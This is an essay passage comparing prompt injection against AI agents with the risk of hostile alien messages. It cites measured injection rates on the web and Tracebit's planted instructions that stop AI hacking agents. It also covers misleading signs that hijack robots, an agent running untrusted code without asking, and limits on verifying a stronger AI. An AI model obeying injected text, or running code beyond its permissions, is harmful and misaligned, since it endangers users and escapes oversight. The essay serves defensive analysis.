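*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections of hostile text, or one for every 78,000 addresses. An agent that read 1,000 of these pages a day, chosen at random, would meet an injection about every 78 days, and a million such agents would together meet about 13,000 a day.

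The true rate is probably higher. The search looked for known patterns in text, so it missed injections in images and could not detect sites that show hostile text only to AI agents. Most of its data came from Common Crawl, a public archive that contains little from social media or pages that require a login. But many of the injections were not attempts to steal. Some website owners wanted to protect their content from AI systems or identify bots among their visitors.

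Google also scanned Common Crawl and found mostly prank and experimental injections, with little sophistication. But its count of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

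Hidden instructions are not a reliable sign of hostility. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) reports that people on GitHub use hidden instructions for AI mainly to direct their own agents, so a filter that removed all such text would mostly interfere with legitimate work. Defenders also use planted instructions to stop attacks. In *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Schneier describes how researchers at the security company Tracebit placed injections beside passwords and other secrets on Amazon's cloud service, instructing any AI hacking agent to do something its developer forbids, such as explain how to make anthrax spores. Tracebit found that this was often enough to make the agent shut down.

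With counts like these, a company can estimate how many attacks a detector will see and how many false alarms it will raise. Nobody can do this for alien messages. Astronomers have confirmed none, so they cannot measure what share are hostile, and a first message would give them a sample of one. The limits of a sandbox do not depend on knowing that share.

### One failure or many

AI developers usually survive their mistakes, which offsets much of the advantage attackers gain from their knowledge. Suppose a flaw lets an attacker succeed in one of every 10,000 sessions. A service with a million sessions a day would have about 100 failures on the first day. Its engineers could study them, fix the flaw and measure whether the fix worked. The recipients of an alien program might run it thousands of times without trouble and have no second chance after the first failure.

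A small failure rate therefore means different things in the two cases. If an assistant loses $500 in one week out of every 1,000, the average loss is 50 cents a week, and its owner may reasonably accept that risk. A 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction can't be treated as a small regular loss, because nobody would be left to average it with the other 999 outcomes.

Some failures of AI agents are also permanent. A company cannot recall stolen customer records any more than scientists could recall a published alien message, and a developer cannot recall every copy of an open model after someone finds a backdoor in it. The harm also grows as people let AI do more. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes research by Alvaro Cardenas, Cihang Xie and others on how text in a robot's surroundings can be used to control its decisions. A later patch would not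 undo the injuries if a misleading sign made a vehicle drive into a crowd.

SETI researchers could still adopt this kind of testing. An exercise like *A Sign in Space* could include a hostile program and a team trying to get it out of an isolated computer. That would reveal careless mistakes, such as a forgotten network connection, but it would be less useful for judging whether the isolation would stop a sender much more capable than the testers.

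Refusing to read is also more practical for astronomers than for AI agents. A robot on a public road has to read signs, and an email assistant has to read strangers' mail, but astronomers have no deadline and could leave a recording unread for decades. However, everyone with a suitable receiver would have to refuse. Cancelling SETI would not be enough, because most telescopes would keep running. Another commenter on Barnett's post adds that nearly all astronomy collects data from space, so someone studying gamma-ray bursts might find the message first.

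### When an AI model decodes the signal

Both problems would arise together if scientists used AI to decode an alien message. Garrett expects decoding to rely heavily on machine learning. A laboratory might, for example, give an AI agent the recording, a tool for running programs and web access, and ask it to find out what the message means.

At first, the sender's ignorance would protect the agent much as it protects other computers. The sender does not know English or how the model turns text into tokens. Suppose the software converts the signal into what amounts to random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Even if 10¹⁸ of them would hijack the model, and the message were long enough to contain a billion sequences, the chance of including a working one would be about

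10⁹ × 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁻⁷³

The protection weakens as the model decodes the message. Once the model can read the alien language, an instruction in that language could influence it as an English one does, which would make the message executable relative to the agent.

The tool for running programs creates a more direct route, because programming agents routinely test ideas by writing and running code. An agent that suspected part of the signal was a program might run it to check, without asking anyone, because its user had told it to decode the message. The agent could then run alien code as an ordinary step in the analysis, which is what Carrigan feared and Leech showed to be almost impossible by accident. The laboratory would need its software to enforce a rule that alien code runs only on a simulated machine with no connection to the agent's other tools.

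If the agent had web access, the most dangerous text it read in the early stages would probably come from people rather than aliens. Garrett expects fabricated decodings and deliberate misinformation to spread soon after a confirmed detection. An agent looking for other researchers' progress would read some of this material, and any of it could contain a prompt injection in plain English. Restricting the agent to offline copies of the recording and a few checked reference works would remove most of this risk.

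A decoding can also be wrong without any attack. Garrett warns that a model can produce fluent interpretations that reflect its training. Coherence is weak evidence that a decoding is correct, because even a genuine message may have more than one coherent interpretation. Some claims about nature in the decoded message could be tested, but that might take years. Agreement between several models would also prove little if they had all been trained on the same human texts.

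A laboratory could instead have the model study the first half of the message and commit to an interpretation, then test whether that interpretation predicts the second half. If each bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1, a model guessing at random would have a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 10⁻³⁰, of getting 100 bits in a row right. The test should use parts that do not copy earlier ones, because a model can predict repeated material without understanding it. The laboratory could also give the model a shuffled version of the signal. If the model found an equally impressive message there, the first one probably came from its training.

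Self-modifying communication would make such mistakes harder to contain. According to the Oxford essay, after one error the receiver interprets everything that follows with the wrong rules. A decoder with a 1% chance of error at each of 100 rule changes would have only a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of ending with the right rules. Even after an error, its output might remain fluent.

### Whether human AI could act as an antivirus

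Turchin distinguishes naive civilisations from expert ones, which have powerful AI that can recognise an attack in a signal. He hopes humanity will become an expert civilisation before it finds a message. But an AI has to read a message to inspect it, so the message may influence the inspection. Tracebit's result shows that this can happen to a capable agent, since a few planted sentences were often enough to stop one. Unlike an alien sender, a human saboteur would know what human developers forbid their models to do.

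The alien AI might also be far more capable. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) considers a probe from Earth that meets an alien AI, and argues that the alien AI has probably had much longer to develop. It extends the argument to a program received by signal, and concludes that a human AI could not prove the program safe even if it had the program's complete code.

The proof relies on Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if *X* has a proof in this system, then *X* is true", the theorem implies that the system can also prove *X*. The paper takes *X* to be "the alien program is safe" and argues that the human AI cannot prove this because the alien program has greater powers of deduction.

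Löb's theorem is an obstacle to proving an alien program safe when the proof depends on the program's own reasoning. If the program takes any action that it has proved harmless, for example, the human AI would have to show that whatever the program proves is true. A consistent system cannot do that in general even for its own proofs, let alone for those of a stronger system, so the human AI might have no way to verify the program's judgement. It could still verify limits on what the program can reach. Even a simple checker can prove that a program with no means of sending data will never send any, however clever the rest of the program is.

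The harm a mistaken antivirus could do depends on how people use its verdict. If scientists run every program it calls safe, a hostile message has to influence only one bit, the choice between "safe" and "dangerous". They could instead stop any program it calls dangerous and keep all their other precautions for those it calls safe. A message that fooled the antivirus would then be no more dangerous than if there had been no antivirus. But scientists might find it hard to keep to this rule after an impressive AI had told them that the program was harmless.

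### What ordinary computer security already covers

A computer security specialist could object that the comparison with alien signals is unnecessary. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) presents prompt injection as the latest result of mixing data with commands, the same mistake that causes buffer overflows and SQL injection. Telephone networks once carried callers' voices and the signals that controlled the switches on the same line, so anyone who played the right tone could make free calls. The telephone company solved the problem by redesigning the network to carry the control signals separately. Least privilege, confinement and integrity labels all date from the 1970s and were developed independently of SETI.

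This objection is largely correct for people who build AI agents. An engineer protecting an email assistant will learn more from EchoLeak than from *A for Andromeda*. No precaution in the SETI literature improves on a well-designed sandbox, and Carrigan borrowed his proposals from computer security.

The comparison is more useful for sorting defences. If a sender's ability is unknown and nobody has seen its messages before, a defence can't depend on examples of past attacks, a known attack rate or a second chance. Defences that would still work include a printer that can only make dots and a reader that can only answer "yes" or "no". These are also the least likely to fail when a human attacker invents something new. Many security specialists have reached the same conclusion without considering aliens.

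SETI researchers have more to gain from the comparison, because their debate has mostly concerned a virus that infects computers by accident or an AI that talks its way out of a box. Experience with AI agents suggests another, less dramatic possibility, that a decoding tool with too many permissions could run part of the message during routine work.

### The cost of treating everything as hostile

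The other objection is that precautions can cost more than the attacks they prevent. A hypothetical company receives 100,000 outside emails a year, ten of which contain an attack on its AI assistant. Each successful attack costs $100,000. Having a person handle an email instead of the assistant, or approve the assistant's proposed action, costs $1.

The company could let the assistant handle everything, have people handle all outside email, or require human approval only when an email leads the assistant to send private data or money. Suppose 2% of emails need this approval and it prevents 90% of the losses. The table shows the expected yearly cost, including losses, if each attack has a 1% or a 30% chance of success without these checks.

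| Policy | Attacks succeed 1% of the time | Attacks succeed 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant handles everything | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| People handle all outside email | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| People approve only risky actions | $3,000 | $32,000 |

At a 1% success rate, treating every outside email as hostile costs $100,000 to prevent $10,000 of losses. It is cheaper than doing nothing only if more than 10% of attacks succeed. Checking only risky actions is cheapest in both columns, but that assumes the people checking prevent 90% of the losses. If they approved requests as carelessly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment and prevented only 14%, the policy would cost about $10,600 at the 1% success rate, slightly more than the $10,000 lost with no checks.

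A similar calculation is possible for an alien message. Let *h* be the chance that the message is hostile, *B* the benefit of reading a friendly one and *H* the harm from a hostile one. Reading is better than refusing if

(1 − *h*)*B* > *hH*

A commenter on *Could a single alien message destroy us* suggests that a message with a 10% chance of being unfriendly may still be worth reading. By this formula, it is worth reading if the harm would be less than nine times the benefit. People who count extinction as thousands of times worse than any benefit would need *h*, the chance that the message is unfriendly, to be far smaller, and nobody knows its value.

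Partial reading may be better than either extreme. Suppose *B* is 1, *H* is 1,000 and *h* is 1%. Reading and running everything has an expected value of 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, while refusing has a value of 0. If a strict picture checker preserved half the benefit and made harm 1,000 times less likely, the expected value would be 0.495 − 0.01 = 0.485. The checker might preserve more than half, because a friendly sender would probably understand the receivers' dilemma and keep its message fairly simple, as the commenter on Centauri Dreams observed.

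Refusal has a value of 0 only if everyone refuses. If one laboratory destroys its copy and another runs the program, both face the danger, but the first has given up its chance to study the message and warn the second.
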